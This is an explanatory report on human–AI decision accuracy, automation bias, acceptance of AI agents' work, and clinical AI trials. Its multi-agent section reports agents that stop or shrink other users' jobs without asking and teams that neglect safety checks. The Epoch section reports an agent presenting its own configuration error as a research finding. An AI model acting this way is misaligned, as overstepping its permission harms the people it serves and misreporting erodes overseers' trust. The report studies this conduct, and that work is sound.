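Suppose an X-ray model is right in 90% of cases, and the radiologist using it is right in 85% of the cases where the model is right and 40% of those where it is wrong. The radiologist's overall accuracy is then 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 80.5%. If the hospital buys a model that is right in 95% of cases and the radiologist's two rates stay the same, overall accuracy rises to 82.8%. But radiologists who seldom see a mistake may check less carefully, and the remaining mistakes may be harder to spot. If the radiologist is right in only 10% of the cases where the new model is wrong, overall accuracy is 81.3%, a gain of less than one percentage point even though the model makes half as many errors. If the new model were right in 92% of cases, the same drop from 40% to 10% would leave overall accuracy at 79%, lower than before the upgrade.

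The radiologist improves on the model only if they correct more of its errors than they introduce by overruling its right answers:

(1 − a) × q > a × (1 − p).

In the first example, people correct the model in 4% of all cases and wrongly overrule it in 13.5%. With q at 0.40, they would have to end up right in more than 95.6% of the cases where the model is right to beat the model alone. It is harder for a person to improve on the accuracy of a better model. With the better model and q at 0.10, they would have to end up right in more than 99.5% of the cases where the model is right.

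This formula does not show whether the person benefits from the model. That requires their accuracy without it, preferably measured on the same cases.

### Measuring reliance

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, collected the necessary data from 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After giving an answer, the physician saw the answer from CORA, a system in which a language model searches medical texts and cites passages from them. The physician then judged whether each citation supported CORA's answer, and could change their own. The published counts give these figures:

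| Physicians' accuracy | CORA right (644 decisions) | CORA wrong (92 decisions) | All 736 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before seeing CORA's answer | 73% | 52% | 70.8% |
| After seeing it | 90% | 34% | 82.6% |

The physicians improved with CORA's advice but remained less accurate than CORA, which was right 87.5% of the time. The advice raised their accuracy by 16 points on questions CORA got right and lowered it by 18 points on questions CORA got wrong. They gained overall because CORA was right seven times as often as it was wrong. Some of the gain may have come from thinking about each question a second time, since no group did so without CORA.

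The value of q, here 34%, combines physicians who gave up a correct answer with those who were wrong from the start. Two narrower measures separate them. *Relative AI reliance* is how often a person who starts out wrong switches to the model's answer when the model is right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often a person who starts out right keeps their own answer when the model is wrong. Someone who always followed the model would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and someone who always ignored it would score the reverse. The physicians scored 64.3% and 64.6%, so they could tell good advice from bad to some extent.

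Physicians were much more likely to accept CORA's answer when they thought a citation supported it. When CORA was right and they had started out wrong, they switched to its answer in 77% of cases with an apparently supportive citation and 34% of cases without one. When CORA was wrong and they had started out right, they kept their own answer in 8 of 23 cases with an apparently supportive citation and 23 of 25 without one. They often failed to notice when a cited passage discussed the right disease but did not establish the answer. The groups of 23 and 25 cases are small, and the researchers did not assign citations at random. Physicians who already found an answer convincing may have rated its citations more generously.

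Both narrower measures require the person to commit to an answer before seeing the output. In many workflows the output is already on the screen when the person starts, so a hospital can measure only p and q.

### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept automated advice and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, as when a radiologist orders a biopsy of a harmless shadow because the program marked it. It also leads to errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a radiologist glances at an unmarked image and overlooks a tumour.

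In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. A real product that made so many errors would probably lose its users' trust, so the effect may not be as large in practice.

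Training does not remove the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. One group could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations, and the other a version with deliberate errors in three of the cases. About 70% of the physicians in each group consulted the recommendations, NEJM Clinician reports.

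The group given flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other group, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points on average. The trial had no group without advice, so it cannot show whether wrong advice is worse than none. Physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study performed worse with wrong advice than with none, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals with the same result.

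Two recent studies differ widely on how often AI errors mislead pathologists. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above 25%. Wrong AI advice led them to abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, while correct advice led them to fix an error in 29. These reversals were no more frequent under time pressure, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth. In a randomised crossover trial, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) found that pathologists adopted a harmful error from the AI in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%, and that the AI improved their judgements more often than it worsened them.

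The second rate looks far safer partly because the lung model was wrong in only 120 of those observations, which meant the rate could not have exceeded 2.3% however much the pathologists deferred to it. The 12 harmful adoptions are 10% of those 120 wrong predictions. A rate of harm across all cases combines the model's error rate with people's reliance on it, so a hospital that plans to change the model needs to know each separately.

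Inexperienced people may have the most to gain from a model's output and the most to lose. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions helped less-experienced physicians diagnose rare blood diseases but did not help specialists, and biased suggestions markedly reduced the gain. Over time, relying heavily on a model could also erode a person's own skill.

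*Trusting the Tool* cites evidence for two ways to reduce excessive reliance on AI advice. One is to have people decide before they see the advice. The other is to explain the advice, which helps if checking the explanation is easier than solving the problem alone but can otherwise make excessive reliance worse. Neither method is dependable. In a study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians always answered first but still abandoned a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a citation seemed to support a wrong one.

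### Wrongful dismissal

People also reject correct advice, an error known as wrongful dismissal. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians kept a wrong answer in 61 of the 171 cases where CORA could have corrected them. At a conference, Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School described a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, according to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*. The model had a higher AUC than 78% of the radiologists, but access to it did not improve their accuracy on average. The radiologists gave its output too little weight, which the researchers call automation neglect.

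The model helped most when it was confident and the radiologist was uncertain, and its uncertain output made results worse. Rajpurkar therefore proposed that the AI read the cases it is confident about and clinicians read the rest, seeing the AI's output only when they are unsure. This would prevent clinicians from overruling the AI's correct, confident answers, but nobody would catch its confident errors, so q would be zero for those cases.

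Reducing one kind of error can increase the other. A warning that the model makes mistakes may lead people to reject more of its right answers as well as more of its wrong ones. Let p be the share of cases people get right when the model is right, and q the share they get right when it is wrong. A one-point change in p affects team accuracy nine times as much as a one-point change in q if the model is 90% accurate, and 19 times as much if it is 95% accurate. Judging teams by average accuracy therefore favours those that defer to a good model, even if the few errors that get through are serious. A hospital that cares more about missed cancers than needless scans should calculate p and q separately for patients with and without cancer.

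### What newer models and interfaces have changed

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments in many fields. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Teams did better than people alone when people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people.

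In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4. Access to the model made no significant difference to the physicians' scores. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

A later trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, changed how physicians worked with GPT-4. It used the same cases and scoring with 70 clinicians. The clinician and the model each analysed a case, and the model then listed where they agreed and disagreed and criticised both sets of diagnoses. Clinicians who saw the model's analysis before doing their own scored 85%, those who saw it afterwards scored 82%, and those with conventional resources scored 75%. GPT-4 alone scored 87%.

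The model alone and the clinicians without it both scored close to their 2024 trial results, so Everett and colleagues attribute the gain to the new workflow. That is plausible, but it relies on comparing two separate trials. Also, the 75% came from the first answers of the same clinicians who later saw the model's analysis, so part of their rise to 82% may be due to reconsidering the cases.

The order in which the clinicians and the model gave their diagnoses affected both. When clinicians went first, the model's three diagnoses matched all of theirs in 48% of a sample of cases, compared with 3% when the model went first. The model had apparently copied the clinicians' ideas, which makes a second opinion less likely to reveal a mistake. Clinicians who saw the model's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. This conflicts with the usual advice to have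 people decide first, although the trial did not test how well either group resisted wrong answers.

Clinicians with a language model now outperform those without one on several measures of diagnosis, according to the overview of trials in *AI Consilium* (2026), though the size of the gain varies and publication bias may inflate it. They still do not reliably outperform the model alone. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that AI agents carry out and update as new studies appear, estimates that across all fields, people working with AI perform 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (interval 0.18 to 0.52). This overlaps with the 2024 estimate, so it is not clear evidence that teams have become worse. A larger gap would not be surprising, however, because better models outperform people on more tasks, and those are the tasks where Vaccaro and colleagues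 found losses.

Newer interfaces can also give advice before the person has formed an opinion. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested a voice-based system that makes suggestions while the physician is still questioning the patient and reported a sign of overreliance.

As models improve, q also becomes harder to measure. To estimate it to within ten points, researchers need roughly 100 cases in which the model is wrong. That takes about 800 decisions at CORA's error rate and about 4,400 at the lung pathology model's. Researchers can plant errors instead, as the trial in Pakistan did, but people who see an error in every second case may become more suspicious than in ordinary use. Planting errors at close to the model's real rate avoids this but requires a much larger study.

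## When an organisation can accept an agent's work

The physicians and radiologists in the studies above used a model's output as advice. An agent can instead deliver finished work, such as a change to a program or a set of slides, and someone then has to decide whether to use it. Developers usually score such work with an automated check, which covers only the properties that somebody thought to specify, while the people who use the work also judge it by unwritten standards.

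Suppose a hospital asks an agent to fix a bug in its chest X-ray program, which marks the wrong patient's image when two arrive together. The agent changes the code, and a test with two simultaneous images passes. But the new code writes patients' names to a log file, which hospital policy forbids. It also duplicates a function the program already has, so programmers will have to make any later change to that function in two places. The hospital's programmers would reject this fix. They never told the agent about either standard, because all their colleagues already know both.

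### How much time an agent saves

Imperfect work can still be worth having if correcting it is quicker than starting from nothing. For one task:

time saved = unaided time − (prompting + waiting + reviewing + repairing).

Waiting for an agent counts as time spent only if the person cannot do something else in the meantime. Suppose a programmer would need 60 minutes to make a fix by hand. With an agent, the programmer spends 5 minutes writing instructions, 5 waiting, unable to do other work, and 15 reviewing the result, for a total of 25. If the result is usable as it is, the agent saves 35 minutes. If it needs 20 minutes of repairs, the agent saves 15. If the programmer has to discard it and make the fix by hand, the job takes 25 minutes longer than it would have without the agent.

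If the programmer accepts a share *a* of the agent's work and redoes the rest by hand, the average time saved is *a* × unaided time − overhead, where overhead is the time spent prompting, waiting and reviewing. The agent therefore breaks even when *a* equals the overhead divided by the unaided time.

| Task by hand | Prompting, waiting and reviewing | Share that must be acceptable to break even | Average saving if half is acceptable |
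|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 25 minutes | 83% | −10 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 25 minutes | 42% | 5 minutes |
| 5 hours | 60 minutes | 20% | 90 minutes |

An agent that often fails can still be worth using on long tasks, as long as reviewing its work is much quicker than doing the task. Review is not always that quick. For example, checking a financial model properly can mean rebuilding part of it.

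The formula also leaves out errors that the reviewer misses. If one accepted change in 20 contains a fault that later takes five hours to trace, that adds an average of 15 minutes per accepted change and reduces the 35-minute saving to 20. Reviewers who trust the agent too much will spend less time reviewing and more time tracing faults. The agent may also create work for other people. It can save its user an hour but take half an hour from the colleague who has to approve the result.

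### Code that passes the tests

Software projects are a good place to measure acceptance because their maintainers decide which changes to merge into the shared code. METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real bug reports. They reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. For the main analysis, METR sent the maintainers only changes that had passed the benchmark's tests and counted those that failed as rejected.

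The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human-written fixes and accepted only 68% of them, although all had once been merged. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores, compared with 35 points before it, and the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed.

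An organisation judging an agent should likewise measure how often its reviewers accept work by its own staff. If they send back a third of the staff's work and half of the agent's, the agent is closer to the staff's standard than it would seem from its rejection rate alone.

Some of the rejected changes did not fix the reported problem or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Test scores and acceptance improved at different times. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, many changes went from failing the tests to failing only on code quality, so the test score rose while acceptance hardly changed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality. A team that watched only the test score would have overestimated the first upgrade and underestimated the second.

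METR also found weak evidence that acceptance was rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. When it included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

Tests can also reject good work. As OpenAI points out, the author of a change writes tests to check that particular change, so the tests may reject a different but valid solution. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample. Maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 bug reports, and found a valid fix for only one report.

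The study does not show that agents are incapable of writing acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt in one harness, with no chance to respond to the maintainers' comments, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. METR expects that better prompting could remove many of the quality problems. The models are also more than a year old. However, the maintainers would normally have required tests but ignored their absence in the study, which favoured the agents.

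### Developers who expected to be faster

A randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025 measured how AI affected the time developers took to complete tasks. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

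The result surprised METR's researchers, partly because, as METR later explained, the best models of the time could already solve 40% to 52% of the SWE-bench Verified issues on their own. The slowdown is a little easier to understand if maintainers would reject half of those solutions. The developers also knew their projects well, so they worked quickly without the agent, which left less time for it to save.

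The trial is now out of date because the tools have improved so much since. METR began a follow-up later in 2025, but by early 2026 it had run into the problem that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. The early estimates suggested a speed-up but were too uncertain to rule out no effect.

Leaving such tasks out of a trial can hide a real benefit. Suppose a developer's tasks all take equally long by hand, and AI halves the time for half of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%, but if the developer submits only the tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the trial will show no saving. Asking developers how much time they save would avoid the problem of refusals, but in 2025 their estimates were wrong by about 39 percentage points.

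### Complete professional tasks

Outside software, there is often no test to pass, so researchers ask experienced professionals to write a rubric, a list of criteria for grading the work. Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026) worked with 502 current and former investment bankers to build *BankerToolBench*, a set of 100 tasks that junior bankers do. One task is to model a leveraged buyout, the purchase of a company largely with borrowed money. The agent has to find the company's accounts, project its finances, work out how much debt it can carry and deliver a spreadsheet that a senior banker can check. Bankers took 5 hours on average to complete a task, and up to 21 hours.

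Most rubrics contain more than 100 pass-or-fail criteria, weighted from 1 (nice to have) to 10 (critical). GPT-5.4, the best of the nine models tested, failed nearly half of the criteria, and bankers considered none of its work ready to send to a client. One common problem was inconsistency between files, such as a slide giving different figures from the spreadsheet behind it.

The instructions made the tasks somewhat easier than the real job, because they spelled out conventions that a banker with some experience might already know. Much stronger models have appeared since GPT-5.4, so the zero applies to the models of early 2026, not today's best.

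A weighted average can also make unusable work look good. If the weights in a rubric add up to 500 and a critical criterion has a weight of 10, failing it lowers the score by only 2 percentage points. A pitch with the wrong purchase price could therefore score 98%, even though no bank would send it. A buyer should ask for the share of an agent's outputs that pass every critical criterion, as well as the average score.

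Whether an organisation can accept an agent's work also depends on the quality it requires. An MIT study described in Fortune (2026) rated AI work from 1 to 9, with 7 meaning usable without edits and 9 meaning superior. In late 2025, models reached 7 on roughly 65% of tasks, but their chance of reaching 9 never exceeded 50%. The same agent could be good enough for an internal summary but not for a client document.

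Newer models have closed some of these gaps. In *Benchmarking AI Performance on End-to-End Data Science Projects*, Hughes and Alexander (2026) gave models an assignment for upper-year undergraduates, which was to choose a public dataset, clean and analyse it, and write a short paper. GPT-4o scored 32%, while GPT-5.2 scored 82% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 85%, both above the 80% needed for an A-. The newer models were still weaker on parts that need judgement, such as the abstract. Each model produced only five projects, and another model graded them, so small differences between the top models mean little, but the improvement over GPT-4o is far too large to dismiss.

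In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six of the latest models on 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing a graphic or planning an experiment. Each model had roughly the context that a new employee would get, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt without human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the criteria on average. This 65% is a share of criteria, whereas MIT's is a share of tasks. By Epoch's standards for its employees, the work on every task would have needed revision or been rejected.

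The models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis. In one experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a finding about the models being tested. Code that runs without an error can still contain this kind of mistake. A reviewer who reads only the conclusions may miss it, and a reviewer needs to know enough about such experiments to doubt the result.

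Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested met the standard for employees. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of general capability.

However, Epoch had removed the task of making a basic chart from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing tasks that models can do keeps a test informative, but it also means the 65% understates how much of Epoch's work AI can handle. A research group's standards for graphics and experiments may also be higher than many employers need.

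Other organisations are also handing over work one task at a time. In Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), a survey of 1,106 employed adults, 20% said that AI now handles at least one task they used to give to a coworker or contractor. An organisation can benefit from an agent that does only part of a job, but it needs to know which tasks the agent completes to the organisation's standard and how long the work takes to review.

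### Agents working in teams

Once an organisation accepts one agent's work, it may want several agents to share a larger job. The tests described so far ran one agent at a time, so their results may not apply to groups of agents. An agent that has the whole task has good reason to check the finished product, but when eight agents split the task, each can do its part correctly while nobody checks the whole.

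*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine, all using the same Claude model. In the team, a manager divided each job into eight parts, one for each of eight programmers. One job was to build a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, with treatment costing $4,000 and discharge $500.

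No program could both catch 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people, which brought the average cost to at least $1,445. A program that kept to $1,000 could treat only 14 people and so would catch at most half of the cases. The agents therefore had to choose which goal to favour. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs had a sensitivity about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1 point for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

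Stronger models did not always have larger gaps. On a second job, a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A team's good result on one task is therefore a poor predictor of its result on the next. In both jobs, programs that did worse on safety generally did better on the business goal, so the teams made a different trade-off rather than programming badly. The difference would still be dangerous for a hospital that expected the single agent's caution.

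To find the cause, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the agents' logs. Teams ran the complete sepsis program on real data less often than single agents, noticed harmful results less often and were less likely to fix the ones they noticed. An agent in a team might leave the problem to another agent or explain it away. In people this is called diffusion of responsibility. Across the five models, sensitivity was 24 points higher for single agents than for teams, but the gap shrank to 4 points after accounting for differences in testing, discovery and repair. The model that labelled the logs knew how each run had ended, which could have biased its labels. The same explanation also fitted the recommender less well.

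The most effective remedy was for the manager to write a safety specification for the whole program before dividing the work, and to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the result, with permission to change any file. On the sepsis task, this brought teams into the single agent's range with every model. On the recommender, teams came within a few points with every model except Opus 4.6, where they remained 8 points short. Having programmers review each other's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. On the sepsis task, telling all eight programmers that each was personally responsible for safety did not help either.

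These agents shared a goal, but those in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) each served a different person while drawing on the same resource. The paper compares them with a single coordinator that served everyone. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams whose agents could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible value with Claude Opus 5, while the coordinator achieved 64%. Many agents never acted. With GPT-5.6-sol, the share of agents that acted fell from 82% in teams of four to 25% in teams of sixteen.

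Some GPT and Qwen agents also stopped or shrank other people's jobs without asking, about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually produced more value in total, so measuring only the group's output would have made the interference look like a success. But a researcher whose job an agent stopped would be unlikely to find the work acceptable. Adding an agent to direct the others raised the scores of Claude teams of every size.

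In a simulated clinic with a full calendar, agents had to fit in urgent patients by moving routine appointments and rebooking the displaced patients. The Opus 5 team succeeded in 70.5% of cases and the coordinator in 84.3%. When facts about a patient's urgency arrived over several calls, the agent handling the case often had all of them but still did not book a visit in time. Opus 5 teams did better when their agents could not message each other and relied on shared patient notes. Telling every agent to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call raised the team's success rate to 95.3%.

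Identical agents can also interfere with each other by making the same choices. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that had to spread out their requests to complete up to eight jobs. Groups using the model Sol completed 6.0 jobs on average. Giving all nine agents the same number in their instructions lowered this to 5.1, while giving each a different number raised it to 7.25. The two sets of instructions contained the same numbers overall, so the gain came from variety within each group. A Gemini model improved in the same way, but Claude Haiku's agents all made the same choice whatever number they received. Testing one of these agents alone could not have exposed the problem, because its choice was poor only when the other eight made it too.

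## From output to action: timing, capacity and delay

Work that meets an organisation's standard still achieves nothing if it arrives too late or nobody is free to act on it. In the chest X-ray program, a correct mark helps a patient only if the radiologist sees it before signing the report, has not already noticed the same thing, and can send the patient for a CT scan. Alerts from the first Epic sepsis model often came after clinicians had begun testing or treatment, so they added no new information. A family doctor interviewed for *Risk prediction tools in multiple long-term conditions management* said that predictions are just "another burden" for a practice with no time to deal with them.

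Saving time at one step does not always benefit the patient. Suppose a hospital does ten CT scans a day and has a two-week queue. If every X-ray report arrives 13 hours earlier, patients join the queue 13 hours earlier, but the hospital still does ten scans a day, so each patient is scanned at the same time as before. Patients benefit only if the hospital adds slots or scans the most urgent cases first.

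### The LungIMPACT trial

*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports a large randomised trial of faster reporting. Between July 2023 and December 2024, a commercial program called qXR analysed chest X-rays that family doctors had requested at five NHS trusts in England. For each weekday at each site, the researchers randomly switched the program's priority function on or off. When it was on, an abnormal result triggered a notification on the radiology worklist so that staff could report that X-ray first. When it was off, staff reported at the usual time. Staff could see the program's marks whether the function was on or off.

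The analysis covered 93,326 X-rays, 45,987 of them from priority days. Doctors later diagnosed lung cancer in 558 of the patients.

| Median time from X-ray to | Priority on | Priority off |
|---|---|---|
| Radiology report | 34 hours | 47 hours |
| Urgent cancer referral | 14 days | 15 days |
| CT scan (all scans) | 53 days | 53 days |
| CT scan (scans within 14 days only) | 8 days | 8 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |
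| Start of treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days |

Only the difference in reporting time is statistically significant. The stage of the cancers at diagnosis did not differ significantly either.

The 13 hours saved are about 1% of the 53-day median time to a CT scan. This is only a comparison of scale, because the median includes every later scan, and many had nothing to do with the X-ray. That is also why the median time to a scan is longer than the median time to a diagnosis. Scans within 14 days were more likely to follow from the X-ray. Their median wait was 8 days, and 13 hours is about 7% of that. Even if those patients had kept the whole saving, it would have been small compared with the variation in their waits, since the middle half waited 5 to 11 days.

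The trial does not rule out a modest benefit. The ratio of average times to diagnosis (geometric means, which limit the influence of very long waits) was 0.98, with an interval from 0.83 to 1.16. Priority could therefore have shortened the average time by up to 17% or lengthened it by up to 16%. The researchers designed the trial to detect a ten-day reduction, and a reduction that large now looks unlikely.

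Nick Woznitza, who led the trial, told UCLH (2026), "The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next". After the report, staff still have to tell the patient, book the CT scan, find a clinic appointment and discuss the case at a meeting of specialists. England's national pathway for lung cancer calls for a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, preferably on the same day. Only 477 patients in the trial had a scan within 72 hours, 241 with priority and 236 without.

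An earlier trial without AI supports this explanation. Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest*, randomly assigned half-day sessions at one London hospital to immediate or standard reporting. In the immediate sessions, a radiographer reported each X-ray before the patient left and offered a same-day CT scan if it looked suspicious. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 32 days, compared with 63 days in the standard sessions. Standard reports took a median of only one hour, so faster reporting cannot by itself explain a difference of a month. Diagnosis was more likely faster because patients were still in the building and could go straight to the scanner. The trial included only 49 cancers, so the true gain may be much smaller than 31 days.

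LungIMPACT did not require the hospitals to offer same-day scans. According to the trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Does triage of chest X-rays with artificial intelligence shorten the time to* (2023), patients on priority days might wait for the result and have a CT scan that day "if possible". There were 88 same-day scans with priority and 84 without. The trial therefore tested the effect of adding priority to an unchanged pathway. UCLH reports that the researchers now want hospitals to redesign the pathway so that a suspicious X-ray automatically triggers CT booking, clinical review and referral before the patient leaves.

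The trial also cannot show whether using the program is better than not using it, because staff had its marks on both kinds of day. The marks themselves may help. In 53 of the 558 patients with cancer, the program flagged the X-ray but the radiology report was normal. These patients waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 days when the program flagged the X-ray and the report was also abnormal. Some of the 53 might have been diagnosed earlier if someone had followed up the program's flag. But their tumours were probably harder to see, and a hospital that followed up every such flag would also investigate many patients without cancer. Experts who reviewed X-rays on which the program and the report disagreed found nothing to act on in 76% of cases.

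### PROTEUS and the decision to refer

An output can arrive in time and still not change the decision. In stress echocardiography, a clinician uses ultrasound to examine the heart while exercise or a drug makes it work harder. If the images suggest badly narrowed arteries, the patient may need angiography, an invasive X-ray examination of those arteries. The company Ultromics developed EchoGo Pro, a program to help with this judgement.

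According to *Machine learning in cardiac stress test interpretation*, the program detected severe coronary disease on stored scans with a sensitivity of 84.4% and a specificity of 92.7%, and clinicians who used it improved their own sensitivity by 10%. In *PROTEUS* (2024), researchers randomly assigned patients at 20 UK centres to standard decision-making or to decisions made with the program's help. This non-inferiority trial did not show that referral decisions made with AI were within a set margin of standard ones or better.

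A trial can fail such a test because it has too little data, even if the decisions were no worse. The European Society of Cardiology reports that 34 of 49 referrals were correct with AI, compared with 27 of 36 without it. Clinicians failed to refer 19 patients in the AI group and 22 in the control group who should have had an angiogram and later had a cardiac event. Clinicians with AI made more correct referrals but also more unnecessary ones, and all the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

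Ultromics' *PROTEUS* attributes the result mainly to a low referral rate. The researchers had based their sample size on a study that ran from 2009 to 2020, in which about 15% of similar patients went on to angiography, but only about 8% did in the trial. One possible reason is that large trials had since found drug treatment to be no worse than invasive treatment for many patients. If so, the action the program was meant to guide had become less common between the trial's planning and its end. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from an interested party. The European Society of Cardiology's *PROTEUS Trial suggests AI for heart scans may benefit decision making* (2024) discloses that two of the researchers founded Ultromics and own shares in it.

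The program's results also usually matched the clinicians' views. *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems*, a study of patients in the trial's AI group, found agreement in 512 cases and disagreement in 113. If the clinicians had reached their views independently, the program could have changed the decision in at most 18% of these cases. Some of the agreement may be due to the program's influence, however, if they had already seen its result.

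The program may have helped more at centres that did fewer of these scans. Medicom reports that the AUC for referral decisions at these centres was 0.58 with AI and 0.33 without it. However, the interval for the difference runs from −0.02 to 0.62, and an AUC of 0.33 is worse than guessing, which suggests that the figure comes from very few patients.

### Net benefit

A correct flag and a false alarm have different consequences, and sensitivity and specificity do not take this into account. *Net benefit* puts both on one scale:

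net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t).

TP is the number of correct flags (true positives), FP the number of false alarms (false positives) and n the number of people tested. The threshold probability, t, is the risk of disease at which a doctor would be equally willing to act or not. A doctor who would order a CT scan for anyone with at least a 5% risk of cancer has a t of 0.05. The fraction t/(1 − t) is then 1/19, which means the doctor would accept 19 needless scans to find one cancer.

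In the example at the start of this report, 20 of 1,000 people had lung cancer, and the program produced 18 correct flags and 98 false ones. With t at 5%, the net benefit is 0.018 − 0.098/19, or about 0.013. That is as good as finding 13 cancers per 1,000 people with no false alarms. The net benefit is zero for scanning nobody and −0.032 for scanning everybody, so the program is the best of the three options.

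Now suppose that scans are scarce and doctors would accept only four needless ones per cancer, which makes t 20%. The program's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed, but its net benefit falls to 0.018 − 0.098/4, or about −0.007, and the hospital would do better to ignore its flags. Acting on the flags is worthwhile only if the positive predictive value, the share of flags that are correct, is larger than t, and here it is about 16%. The hospital could instead have the program flag only higher-risk images.

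A hospital can sometimes work out t from costs. In *A framework for making predictive models useful in practice*, Jung, Kashyap and colleagues (2020) studied a model at Stanford Hospital that predicts which patients will die within a year. A high score prompts staff to offer advance care planning, a conversation about the treatment the patient would want when seriously ill. They estimated that a suitable patient's care costs $28,613 over six months with the conversation and $37,085 without it, a saving of $8,472. For an unsuitable patient, the conversation adds $3,324 to the cost. The break-even value of t is therefore 3,324/(3,324 + 8,472), or 28%. Cost is a narrow measure of such a conversation, as Jung and colleagues acknowledge, because its real purpose is to give patients the care they want.

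### A daily limit on follow-up

The net benefit formula assumes that someone acts on every flag. If staff have time for only a fixed number of patients a day and start with the highest scores, the number of ill patients they reach is that limit multiplied by the precision (positive predictive value) among the top-ranked patients. The order of patients further down the list doesn't affect this number.

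Take two invented models that each sort the same 100 patients, 10 of whom are ill, into three groups.

| | Patients in group | Ill patients, model A | Ill patients, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Middle scores | 15 | 8 | 1 |
| Lowest scores | 80 | 0 | 4 |
| AUC | | 0.94 | 0.76 |

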